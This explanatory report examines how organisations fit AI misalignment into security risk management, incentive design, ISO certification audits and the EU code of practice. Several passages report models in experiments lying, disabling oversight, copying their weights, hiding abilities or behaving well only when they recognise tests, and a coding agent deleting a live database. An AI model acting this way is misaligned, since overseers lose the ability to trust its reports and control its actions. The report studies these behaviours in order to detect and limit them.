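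Expected loss also doesn't show who bears the harm. If the hypothetical developer is worth $2 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that. Their share of the $100 million expected loss is $20 million, and other people bear the remaining $80 million. An assessment that counts only the organisation's own losses would leave out four-fifths of the expected harm, even if its probability estimate and formula were correct.

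Security can handle a risk of unknown probability by limiting the damage it could do. A bank counts the till and limits what a dishonest cashier could take without first estimating the chance that a particular cashier is a thief.

### The model as an insider

The best case for managing misalignment with existing security concepts builds on this habit. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, makes this case in a June 2026 memorandum aimed at the US government, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies and contractors should treat the models they use for sensitive work as possible insider threats.

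The argument for treating AI models as insiders applies the two elements of insider risk, authorised access and harm, to the models. Under official US definitions, an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so a model can be called an insider without settling whether it has intentions.

On access, Pistillo and colleagues report that models now run on classified military networks. GenAI.mil, a US military AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. On harmful action, they match behaviour seen in experiments to categories that insider programmes already use. Secretly reporting an employer to outsiders could count as a leak, and a model copying its own weights elsewhere could count as theft. They also count tampering with a task as sabotage. Models in experiments have tried to gain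 unauthorised access, lie about what they did and disable oversight, all of which would make an insider harder to catch. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in staged adversarial tests may not carry over to real use.

The human cases it cites make the comparison more convincing. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city control over parts of it. This was close to a small loss of control, and it involved no outside attacker.

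Pistillo and colleagues identify a gap in the US government's insider policies. Most of these policies refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel", because their drafters had only humans in mind. An agency may therefore monitor a cleared analyst continuously but have no equivalent duty to monitor an AI agent with the same access, so the agent may pose the greater risk. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and blocking harmful actions, and adding controls that hold even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring. They also want agencies to specify in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

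This approach fixes much of the assessment. A model can be both an asset and a threat, as an employee can. The vulnerability is the model's access, which a security team can reduce without knowing how the model reasons. If the developer's register in the example listed "an AI agent misuses its authorised access", the analyst could draw on incidents and might score likelihood at 3 and impact at 4, giving a product of 12, well above the threshold. The company would then restrict and monitor its agents, which should also make a severe loss of control less likely.

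Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is too strong, because insider programmes rely on facts about people that are not true of models.

People differ, so a company can ask one employee to check another. Suppose one employee in 100 would approve a certain harmful change, and every change needs two approvals. If the two reviewers decide independently, the chance that both approve is one in 10,000. If they are two copies of the same model and respond to the case in the same way, the chance is still about one in 100, and adding more such copies as reviewers would barely lower it. Copying also has an advantage for the defender, because a developer can test a model on thousands of staged cases before giving it any access, which no employer could do with a recruit.

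Models also get their behaviour from training, which the developer controls. An employer mostly chooses among people whose characters are already formed, and it checks their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A new model has no such history. A clearance for one version should not simply carry over to a retrained one, since even a small change can have effects that nobody predicted. Retraining may remove a bad behaviour, but it may also teach the model to hide that behaviour from whatever test exposed it. Telling the difference requires an understanding of training, which insider-threat investigators do not normally learn.

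Finally, most employees would be afraid of losing their jobs or going to prison, and US programmes also try to reach people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act before they commit it. A model has no career or liberty to lose. A developer could threaten to shut it down, but researchers use that same threat in staged tests to provoke misbehaviour. Without deterrence, security depends far more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

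The comparison is therefore most useful for work that security staff already do well, such as restricting access, keeping logs and revoking permissions. A deployer could adopt most of these measures without hiring an AI safety team, provided someone else supplied the adversarial tests. The comparison is less useful to a frontier developer deciding whether to release a model, because controls on the developer's own network will not protect a customer who gives the model access to a power station.

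### What the current frameworks cover

A company can look for an entry on misalignment in published security frameworks instead of writing its own. But many of these frameworks sort risks by type of attack, so harms without an attacker are hard to classify in them.

ATLAS is the clearest case of a security resource built around attackers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on its older catalogue of cyberattacks, and it lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for prescribing no controls. The report was promoting an alternative from Cisco, a networking company, but its criticism is fair with regard to misalignment, because a catalogue of attacks leaves out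 agents that misbehave without an attacker. NIST's draft recommends ATLAS to organisations estimating the impact of AI threats, so those that follow the advice will be working from evidence about attackers.

Cisco presents its framework as a single scheme for both security and safety. Chang and colleagues include alignment with human values in their definition of safety, but the framework covers less than that definition. The security part lists 19 attacker objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants. The safety part lists 25 kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, profanity and unauthorised medical advice. In their discussion of cybercrime law, Chang and colleagues describe misalignment as something that an attacker "coerces" in a model.

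Two earlier cases show what this leaves out. For the agent that found an employee's password in an old log file, the nearest entry is credential theft, which is listed under an attacker's goal of compromising privileges. An analyst could file the incident there, but investigators would then look for an attacker who stole the password. A model that deliberately scores badly on a test of its capabilities has no obvious place in the framework, because it has produced no harmful content and helped no attacker. In July 2026, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* page still described the framework as organised by "attacker objective and attack technique". The framework mainly combines security with content moderation, but a board that sees "safety" in the title could easily believe that it covers misalignment.

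Megas and colleagues explicitly limit NIST's draft to cybersecurity, but several of their measures would also work on a misaligned agent. They advise organisations to give each AI system its own traceable identity and make a human responsible for what it does. For agents used in cyber defence, they recommend the same precautions as for users with special privileges. These measures would help an investigator trace the login with the stolen password back to the agent, but they would not reveal that a model was hiding its abilities.

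The draft may still change. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, record that participants at a January 2026 workshop raised governance challenges and the need for consistent AI terms. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and by mid-November it was still reviewing comments. By then the project had a new name, the Cyber SI Profile. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that an executive order in September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page applies the new term to ordinary generative AI and describes the same cybersecurity project as before, so the new name does not appear to mean that NIST has taken on the control of superhuman systems.

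OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, comes closest to covering misalignment. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, has an entry called "Rogue Agents", which OWASP (2025) links to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Its example is the Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's live database. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the entry as agents "drifting or being compromised", so the entry includes agents that go rogue without an attacker.

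Security firms have begun to interpret the entry broadly. *OWASP ASI10 Explained*, by the security audit company Zealynx, includes reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for, and deceptive compliance, where a system only appears to follow instructions. Under that interpretation, the entry would cover both the agent with the password and the model that hides its abilities. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) added a new top ten for applications based on language models and a standard for controlling agents, to be used alongside the agentic list.

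However, an entry in a top ten is only a start. OWASP emphasises that its agentic risks have already occurred, so the list is more useful for incidents such as deleted databases than for unprecedented catastrophes. Chang and colleagues also find that the OWASP lists lack detail about how attacks appear in practice and are hard to turn into controls. If the invented developer copied "Rogue Agents" into its risk register, someone would still have to design the tests, and a likelihood score of 1 would still remove the entry from the list of risks to treat.

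## Performance measures and the neglect of rare harms

Managers may neglect even a risk that scores high enough for treatment, because they tend to favour work that improves the figures they report. In oil refining, the usual safety figure is the injury rate. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a very low injury rate when it exploded in 2005, and two investigations later described how that rate had reassured the company's executives.

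### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at the refinery were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured another 180 people.

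The Board, a US federal agency, investigated the accident. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries. It is known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker. The Board and the panel both concluded that BP had watched personal safety closely and neglected process safety.

BP's main measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of work injuries and illnesses that the law requires a company to record, per 100 full-time workers per year. A plant with 1,800 full-time workers and 18 such cases in a year would have a rate of 1. If the same workforce had nine cases the next year, the rate would halve, even if nobody had tested a relief valve in either year. BP's rate included deaths but counted each one the same as an injury.

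BP had sensible reasons to track injuries. US law requires companies to report them, and oil companies used injury rates to compare themselves with one another. Everyday accidents also caused most of the harm, with driving accounting for 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003. The Baker Panel found that BP's work on such accidents had succeeded, since its injury rates were better than the industry average and still improving, and did not criticise BP for doing that work.

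The panel found that BP's executives mistakenly treated these rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, until the explosion. It also found that other companies relied on injury rates in the same way. But BP had already acknowledged to the British safety regulator, after three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, that such measures could give a "false sense of security".

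BP also tied pay to the injury rate. In the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, cost measures made up half of the total and safety a tenth, and the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. The refinery manager's 2005 performance contract had targets for injuries, vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gases. Only the oil spill target had even an arguable connection with process safety.

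### The warnings BP had

The refinery's process safety group, a manager and four coordinators, was part of a department for health, safety, security and the environment. The group kept its own figures, but by 2004 none counted towards bonuses or performance contracts.

Several of these figures were poor. Reported losses of containment, in which a substance escapes from its pipes or vessels, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. At the end of 2004, 1,788 equipment inspections were overdue. Staff completed 95% of the safety improvements due in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the bonus change may not explain the whole fall.

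In July 2004, managers at Texas City told the head of BP's refining business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. Four months earlier, a pipe had ruptured there and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The managers presented a plan to improve compliance with rules for everyday work, but no plan for process safety. The next month, the process safety manager told colleagues that the site accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. He added that process safety was easy to ignore because process accidents were so rare.

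Consultants who surveyed the Texas City workforce in late 2004 heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. They concluded that managers paid more attention to individual safety because it affected how they were judged while in the job. The results of neglected maintenance might appear only after they had moved on, and the site had eight plant managers in about six years.

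The most direct evidence that the injury rate affected a decision comes from a BP vice president for safety. He told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

BP's reliance on the injury rate was only one cause of the explosion. The company had also cut the refinery's budget repeatedly, and executives had plenty of warnings. A plan dated eight days before the explosion included a prediction that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Better indicators might have changed little unless executives had also been willing to spend money fixing the problems those indicators revealed.

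Five years later, in April 2010, BP was involved in a similar case when the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig it had leased from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury (one serious enough to keep someone off work), and managers from both companies were aboard that day partly to congratulate the crew. The two disasters are good reason not to treat a low injury rate as evidence that an explosion is unlikely. They don't make a low rate a danger sign, since many sites with low rates never explode.

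### Separate indicators for process safety

After Texas City, safety specialists pressed companies to measure process safety directly. They distinguish lagging indicators, which count past failures, from leading indicators, which measure whether precautions are in place. For a refinery's relief valves, a lagging indicator could be the number that failed to open when needed, and a leading indicator could be the share that staff tested on time.

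The Baker Panel describes *Developing Process Safety Indicators* (HSG254), a guide in which the British regulator recommends using both types of indicator together, an approach it calls "dual assurance". If valves fail even though every one was tested on time, the tests may be inadequate. A plant with no valve failures but many overdue tests may just have been lucky.

In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a standard that sorts such indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of material, with the more serious releases in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts events that put demands on safety systems, and Tier 4 covers how well the plant carries out routine precautions such as maintenance and training.

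Neither approach requires a company to split its management system. In 2006 the BP board committee that oversaw safety began to receive six process safety measures alongside injury and vehicle accident rates. Three were leading indicators, including the number of overdue inspections and tests, and three were lagging indicators, including the number of uncontrolled releases. The same committee could then see if process safety was getting worse while injury rates improved.

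Such figures need careful definition. Some BP refineries counted each overdue piping system as one overdue inspection, while others counted each point on the pipes that was overdue for a wall-thickness measurement. The refinery at Whiting, Indiana, used both methods, which gave totals of 250 and 51,870 overdue piping inspections at the end of 2005. The Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several for vessels and numerous for piping.

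A company can also lose information about rare harms by combining it with other measures. In 2005 the Texas City refinery added "Great Days" to its bonus scheme, meaning days without a safety, environmental or community incident. Only recordable injuries counted as safety incidents, so a day when operators overfilled a tower but nobody was hurt could count as a Great Day. The panel did not consider Great Days an effective measure of process safety.

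Losses of containment at Texas City rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, which is some evidence that process safety indicators can give warning. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, and nobody could have predicted from the figure which tower would overflow. Among BP's other four American refineries, Toledo in Ohio had the most losses of containment in 2005, with 99, while the next highest had 17. Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City, but that was far too late for the 2005 figure to count as a prediction.

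Explosions are so rare that it is harder to establish whether using these indicators prevents them. The case for the indicators rests mainly on engineering. Untested valves are more likely to fail, and a plant that repeatedly leaks flammable material gives it more chances to ignite.

### Why a bonus for one task can weaken another

Economists have a general explanation for why work was neglected at Texas City. The standard example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Opponents of such pay argue that the teacher will concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and the paper sets out when they are right.

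Suppose an engineer at the invented AI developer has two tasks. She spends *m* hours a week fixing known security flaws, which the company can measure, and *h* hours looking for signs of misalignment, which it cannot. Her weekly pay is

*w* = *β* + *αx*, where *x* = *m* + *e*

Here *β* is her salary, *α* is the bonus rate and *x* is the company's measurement of her flaw-fixing, which includes a random error *e*. Her effort has a personal cost *C*(*m* + *h*), which depends only on her total hours. The engineer chooses her hours to maximize her expected pay minus this cost. If she dislikes risk, the random part of her pay adds a cost of ½*rα*²*σ*², where *r* measures her dislike of risk and *σ*² is the variance of the error. The example below assumes that she does not mind risk, so this added cost is zero.

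Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker is content to work up to some limit without a bonus, and is willing to divide those hours as the employer asks. Let that limit be 40 hours, and let the cost of working *T* hours be (*T* − 40)²/2 dollars. Suppose that each task is worth 200 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours are worth more than later ones.

If the company pays only a salary, it can ask the engineer for 20 hours on each task. Her work on each is worth about $894, for a total of $1,789. If the company adds a bonus of $10 for each hour of flaw-fixing, she will work until one more hour costs her $10, which happens at 50 hours. She spends all 50 fixing flaws, because time spent on misalignment is just as tiring and earns no bonus. Although she works 25% more hours, the total value falls to $1,414, or $1,364 after subtracting her $50 cost of effort.

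A smaller bonus does not solve the problem. Even a cent an hour would give her a reason to drop the misalignment work, and the best possible bonus, about $13.66, yields only $1,372. In this example the company should pay no bonus, even though it can measure flaw-fixing accurately.

This result is extreme because the two tasks compete hour for hour. For other cases the paper gives a more general formula. When the company can measure the first task without error and the second not at all, and the engineer still does some of each, the best bonus is

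*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂*d*

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more hour of each task, and *d* is the time lost from the second task for each extra hour on the first. Suppose an extra hour of either task is worth $100 and an hour of flaw-fixing displaces half an hour of misalignment work. The best bonus is then $50 an hour. If an hour of misalignment work is worth $300, the formula gives −$50, so the company would want to discourage flaw-fixing.

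### Who should do the work that is hard to measure

The paper also considers how to divide many small tasks between two workers. It finds that each task should be the responsibility of only one worker, and that the employer should put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. The first worker then gets strong incentives, while the second gets weak ones and has no well-paid task to distract her. Holmstrom and Milgrom needed extra assumptions to make this problem manageable, and they describe the results as suggestive.

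The numbers from the example can illustrate the result for two engineers.

| Arrangement | Hours fixing flaws | Hours on misalignment | Weekly value, less cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do both tasks, salary only | 40 | 40 | $2,530 |
| Both do both tasks, $10 bonus for fixing flaws | 100 | 0 | $1,900 |
| One task each, $10 bonus for fixing flaws | 50 | 40 | $2,629 |

Separate jobs are the best of the three arrangements. Most of their advantage over the second comes from ending the competition between a rewarded task and an unrewarded one, which the company could also do by abolishing the bonus. With salaries alone, mixed jobs yield only about 4% less than separate ones. In the model, separation therefore helps most in companies that insist on rewarding what they can measure.

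Professional motivation could weaken the argument further. The engineer in the example doesn't care which task she does, so the smallest bonus would sway her. Someone who chose the work because she worries about misalignment would probably give up some income to continue it. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, uses a different model and finds that firms have less reason to narrow jobs when workers have moral standards of their own. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom, he also finds that firms have less reason to narrow jobs when one task can more easily replace the other. The case for separate jobs therefore depends partly on the choice of model.

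Work on one task can also help with the other. An engineer who restricts an agent's permissions learns what the agent can reach, which may help her design a realistic test for misalignment. This makes *d* negative in the formula. If each hour of fixing flaws leads her to do an extra half-hour of misalignment work, and an extra hour of either is worth $100, the best bonus rises to $150. Separating the jobs would lose that benefit. This is a good argument for mixed jobs, or at least close cooperation, on agents' access and permissions, where security and safety staff need much of the same knowledge.

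The result applies to individual jobs, and two people in the same department can have different jobs. If the developer moved its 12 safety specialists under the chief information security officer, they could continue to work only on misalignment, but their new manager would be responsible for both misalignment and security. Suppose the board judged that manager on how quickly the department fixed security flaws. Moving two of the specialists to fixing flaws would improve that figure, and the board would have no measure of the tests they stopped running. The manager might sincerely care about misalignment and still move them in a difficult quarter. The model implies that the developer should either make a different executive responsible for misalignment or keep the security figures out of the shared manager's bonus. However, promotion and praise can have the same effect as a bonus, and they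 are harder for a company to abolish.

### What could be counted for misalignment

A typical security dashboard shows how many known flaws staff have fixed, how long the fixes took and how many employees have completed training. These figures can mislead, because a team can fix many trivial flaws and leave a serious one open. But once someone has found a flaw, others can usually agree on what it is and check that the fix worked. Comparable figures for misalignment are harder to interpret.

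| Security measure | Possible measure for misalignment | How the second can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws fixed | Share of staged tests in which the model misbehaves | The model may recognise the tests |
| Time to close a flaw | Time from the first sign of misbehaviour to a decision by someone who can act | It leaves out incidents that nobody noticed |
| Employees who completed training | Share of AI agents' activity that is monitored | The unmonitored part may be the most dangerous |

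Staged tests provide the most direct evidence, but a low rate of misbehaviour can mean either that the model rarely misbehaves or that it could tell it was in a test and behaved differently. A relief valve, by contrast, opens at the same pressure whether or not anyone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models hid their abilities. These experiments show that results can depend on what researchers tell a model about the consequences.

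Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks of a certain kind, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, even though customers will still see misbehaviour in 10% of these tasks.

Even tests that the model cannot recognise can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a single failure. Passing all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But if customers give the model a million such tasks a month, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures. The number of tests run is a weak measure for a different reason, because staff can raise it by writing easy tests.

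Monitoring figures need similar care. A developer might report that it monitors 98% of its agents' activity. If its monitoring catches 80% of harmful actions in that portion, it catches about 78% overall, assuming harmful actions are spread evenly, which they may not be. The unmonitored 2% could include the agents that manage the company's training systems, where a harmful action would matter far more than in a sales report. It would be more useful to report coverage separately for the agents with the most powerful permissions.

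The average time to escalate could look excellent at a developer that misses most incidents, because it includes only the incidents someone noticed. The developer could check for missed incidents with drills. If it planted ten staged incidents in its agents' logs and staff reported four, all within an hour, the average would look very good even though staff had missed six. A drill tests the people and tools that watch the model, so it stays useful even if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

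The British regulator's advice to pair leading and lagging indicators would work here too. The developer could report what share of its agents with powerful permissions it monitors, and how many harmful actions monitoring missed and someone found later. For tests, it could report how many serious findings were still unresolved when it released a model, and how many alignment incidents customers reported afterwards. Unresolved findings would be the nearest equivalent to the overdue safety work at Texas City.

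These figures can share a dashboard with the security figures as long as nobody averages the two together. If 19 security measures are on target and the only misalignment measure is not, an overall score of 95% would hide the problem. BP's Great Days measure could hide problems in the same way.

It is harder to decide whether to tie pay to these measures. At Texas City, work on process safety declined after it stopped counting towards bonuses, which suggests it would be a mistake to leave misalignment out of the bonus formula while security remains in it. But a bonus for a low rate of misbehaviour would reward staff for writing tests that a model can easily pass or recognise. It would be safer to reward work that someone else can verify, such as running drills and resolving findings, and to keep the bonus for security figures small.

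## Standards, laws and audits

A developer that leaves misalignment out of its risk scores and bonuses may still have to work on it because a standard or law requires it. If AI safety is part of a compliance programme, such requirements will largely determine what gets done. Management standards let an organisation choose most of the risks it addresses. The European Union and California have gone further by naming loss of control as a risk in their rules for developers of the most advanced models.

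### What ISO 42001 adds to ISO 27001

Suppose the invented developer already has an ISO 27001 certificate for information security and decides to add ISO 42001 for AI. The two standards share a clause structure, so the developer can extend its existing document control, internal audits and management reviews to AI. ISO 9001 Expert, a website on management standards, reports that most certification bodies prefer a single audit programme for both.

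The developer also has new work, because ISO 42001 requires an AI risk assessment and a separate assessment of each AI system's impact. NIST lists the two as different clauses in its comparison of the standard's final draft with its own AI risk framework. According to SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a compliance software company, the impact assessment must cover harm to individuals, groups and wider society. This improves on a security assessment that counts only the company's own losses. However, SureCloud warns that companies often do the assessment once, at the design stage, and never revisit it.

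ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of 38 controls, or specific measures. The summary page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* lists nine groups of them: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. No group is devoted to misalignment or loss of control. According to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, an organisation identifies its own AI risks, selects the controls that apply, and justifies any exclusions in a statement of applicability.

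A developer can bring misalignment into this management system by listing it as a risk in the risk assessment. The safety team can then use the life-cycle controls, which include testing, to require staged tests. But the developer could also reuse the security team's scoring table, score loss of control as a 5 and accept the risk. It could then test its models only for accuracy, bias and harmful answers, and document the results properly. No clause would specify a test result that stops a release, because ISO keeps performance levels out of its management standards.

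The developer also proposes what the certificate will cover. It could seek certification for only its customer chatbot and leave out the models it is still training, even if those models have more access to its internal systems than the chatbot does.

### What the auditors must know

Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for certifiers that audit organisations against ISO 42001. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of them. The rules make it harder to leave out relevant processes and risks. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment "adequately reflects" the client's activities. If the system depends on a service outside the scope, the client's risk assessment must also address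 that connection. An auditor who understood misalignment could use these rules to ask why a frontier developer had accepted the risk without testing for it.

The auditor might still not understand it. The rules require every auditor on the team to be able to apply knowledge of AI, which is stricter than sending a general auditor with a checklist. But their examples of expertise are technical fields, such as language processing and image recognition, and applications, such as fraud detection and healthcare. A certifier could probably satisfy the rules with a language-processing expert who has never designed a test for deception.

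The auditors may also see only part of the evidence. Before the audit, the client reports any records, source code or data that it considers too confidential to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access. The audit's objectives also depend heavily on the client's choices. The auditors determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls that its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved the objectives it set itself. This last check covers the detection of misalignment only if the developer made it an objective.

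### How long a joint audit takes

ISO 42006 lets a certifier combine the AI audit with audits of other systems, as long as this does not make the audit worse. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose rules accredited certifiers around the world had to follow, set out how to calculate the length of a combined audit in *Application of ISO/IEC 17021 for Audits of Integrated Management Systems* (2023). The certifier works out the time for each standard separately, adds the results and then adjusts the total. A combined audit may take longer than separate ones, but it may not be more than 20% shorter.

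The 20% limit still stands. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, announced in August that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated had replaced the IAF document with its own, with "no substantive change to text". The rules for setting the length of the ISO 27001 part of the audit are newer. TÜV NORD CERT, a German certifier, told clients that every ISO 27001 audit beginning after 31 March 2026 must follow ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024. IAF (2024) lists a new way of counting staff who do identical work among the changes in that standard.

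The size of the permitted cut depends on two percentages. The first is the degree to which the client has merged its documents, reviews, internal audits, objectives and responsibilities. The second measures how far the auditors are qualified for more than one of the standards:

100 × [(*X*₁ − 1) + (*X*₂ − 1) + … + (*X*ₙ − 1)] / [*Z*(*Y* − 1)]

Each *X* is the number of relevant standards one auditor is qualified to audit, *Y* is the number of standards in the audit, and *Z* is the number of auditors. With two standards, the formula gives the percentage of auditors qualified for both.

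Suppose a company has fully merged its systems, and its security audit needs 12 days and its AI audit needs 8.

| Audit team | Auditors qualified for both | Largest cut | Joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two auditors, one standard each | 0% | None | 20 days |
| Two auditors, one qualified for both | 50% | 10% | 18 days |
| Three auditors, two qualified for both | 67% | 15% | 17 days |
| Two auditors, both qualified for both | 100% | 20% | 16 days |

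The limit applies to the total, and the IAF's method has no rule for dividing the cut between the standards. If the certifier divides it in proportion, 9.6 days go to security and 6.4 to AI. If security still takes 12 days, 4 are left for AI, half of what a separate AI audit would take. The certifier must still audit every requirement of both standards, but the team leader has to be competent in only one of them, so a security specialist could lead the audit.

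Some of the time saved is real duplication. IAF lists a single opening meeting and a single closing meeting, one report instead of two, simpler logistics, fewer meetings among the auditors, and checking common elements such as document control only once. If the separate audits take *A* and *B* days, and *s* days of the work in each would repeat work in the other, a joint audit needs

*A* + *B* − *s*

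days. Suppose each audit would spend two days on meetings, reporting and document control. The joint audit then needs 18 days, and a certifier that allows only 16 has to take two days from work that is specific to security or to AI. A 16-day audit loses nothing only if the two audits have four days of work in common, which would be half of the entire AI audit. That could be true of a company whose AI programme consists largely of policies and meetings. It is unlikely at a developer where the auditors need to examine how staff test models. A client can find out by asking how many days the auditors will spend on requirements specific to AI, and how many they would have spent in a separate audit.

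ISO 42006 may rule out the joint-audit discount for AI altogether. It lets a certifier divide the audit time among team members, "but not the reduction of the total audit time" that the calculation produces. On a strict reading, the AI audit must take the full eight days even in a joint audit. On a looser reading, a certifier can't shorten the audit because the team is larger, but can still apply the joint discount afterwards. The last IAF edition, which Japan's accreditation centre, ISMS-AC, translated as *ＩＭＳ認証機関認定の実施に係る指針 MＤ11* (2023), allows certifiers to apply the method to sector-specific standards unless those standards specifically forbid it, which gives the strict reading a little support. A developer that wants a full AI audit can avoid the question by putting the eight days in its contract.

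Certifiers in other fields have already cut the time spent on the second audit. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, received a question about a certifier that was accredited for quality audits but not for environmental ones. The certifier had applied the 20% cut to a combined audit, which left the environmental part "very small and outside any audit time rules". Another question concerned a starting time that a certifier had already reduced by 30%. A further 20% cut would bring the total reduction to 44%.

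### Certificates adopted for show

A company can earn a certificate by writing procedures and updating its records before each audit, while leaving its everyday work much as it was. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling. It is possible because the company usually pays the certifier and knows when the auditors are coming, and customers see only the certificate.

ISO's rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO 42001 clients on AI management, information security or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits. The certifier must also return at least once a year, but a frontier developer may release several models between visits.

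The American study of OHSAS 18001 estimated that certification reduced workplace injuries by 20%, which suggests that certification is not always for show. But that average could hide a good deal of decoupling. The average would also be about 20% if half of the certified workplaces had cut injuries by 40% and the other half had changed nothing, assuming similar injury numbers in both halves. A regulator could tell the two kinds of workplace apart by counting injuries over several years. There is no such count for severe loss of control, so a developer that adopted ISO 42001 for show could look just like one that tests seriously. The tests would reveal the difference, but a buyer who relies on the certificate never sees them.

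### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

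Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory to the code must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment as a possible source. Its definition of deception also covers a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms, a behaviour that had no obvious place in Cisco's framework.

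Signatories may still estimate the risk with a table of likelihood and impact, but a low score is not enough. For loss of control, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They may not proceed until the risk is acceptable, and must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. The invented developer would have to write down why the risk was acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail.

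Under the code, a signatory writes one framework for safety and security and one report per model covering both, but safety mitigations and security mitigations are separate commitments. The security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A model is exempt from this commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The exempt model's developer must still meet the safety commitment. The two commitments overlap on insider threats, which the code defines to include hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

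The code emphasises independence from the people building the product and does not prescribe a separate AI safety department. The surest way for a developer to comply is to have at least one executive who supports and monitors the risk work and does not also run research or product development. A chief information security officer could fill that role. Boards must also ensure that the people responsible for the risks have suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which would make it harder to leave misalignment testing unfunded.

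The regulator also receives better evidence than a certifier is likely to request. Before releasing a model, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months. A competent reader could judge from the samples whether a test was too easy, but the AI Office needs enough staff who can do this. When the Commission published the code, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to increase the office's safety unit to 100 staff and recruit far more technical specialists.

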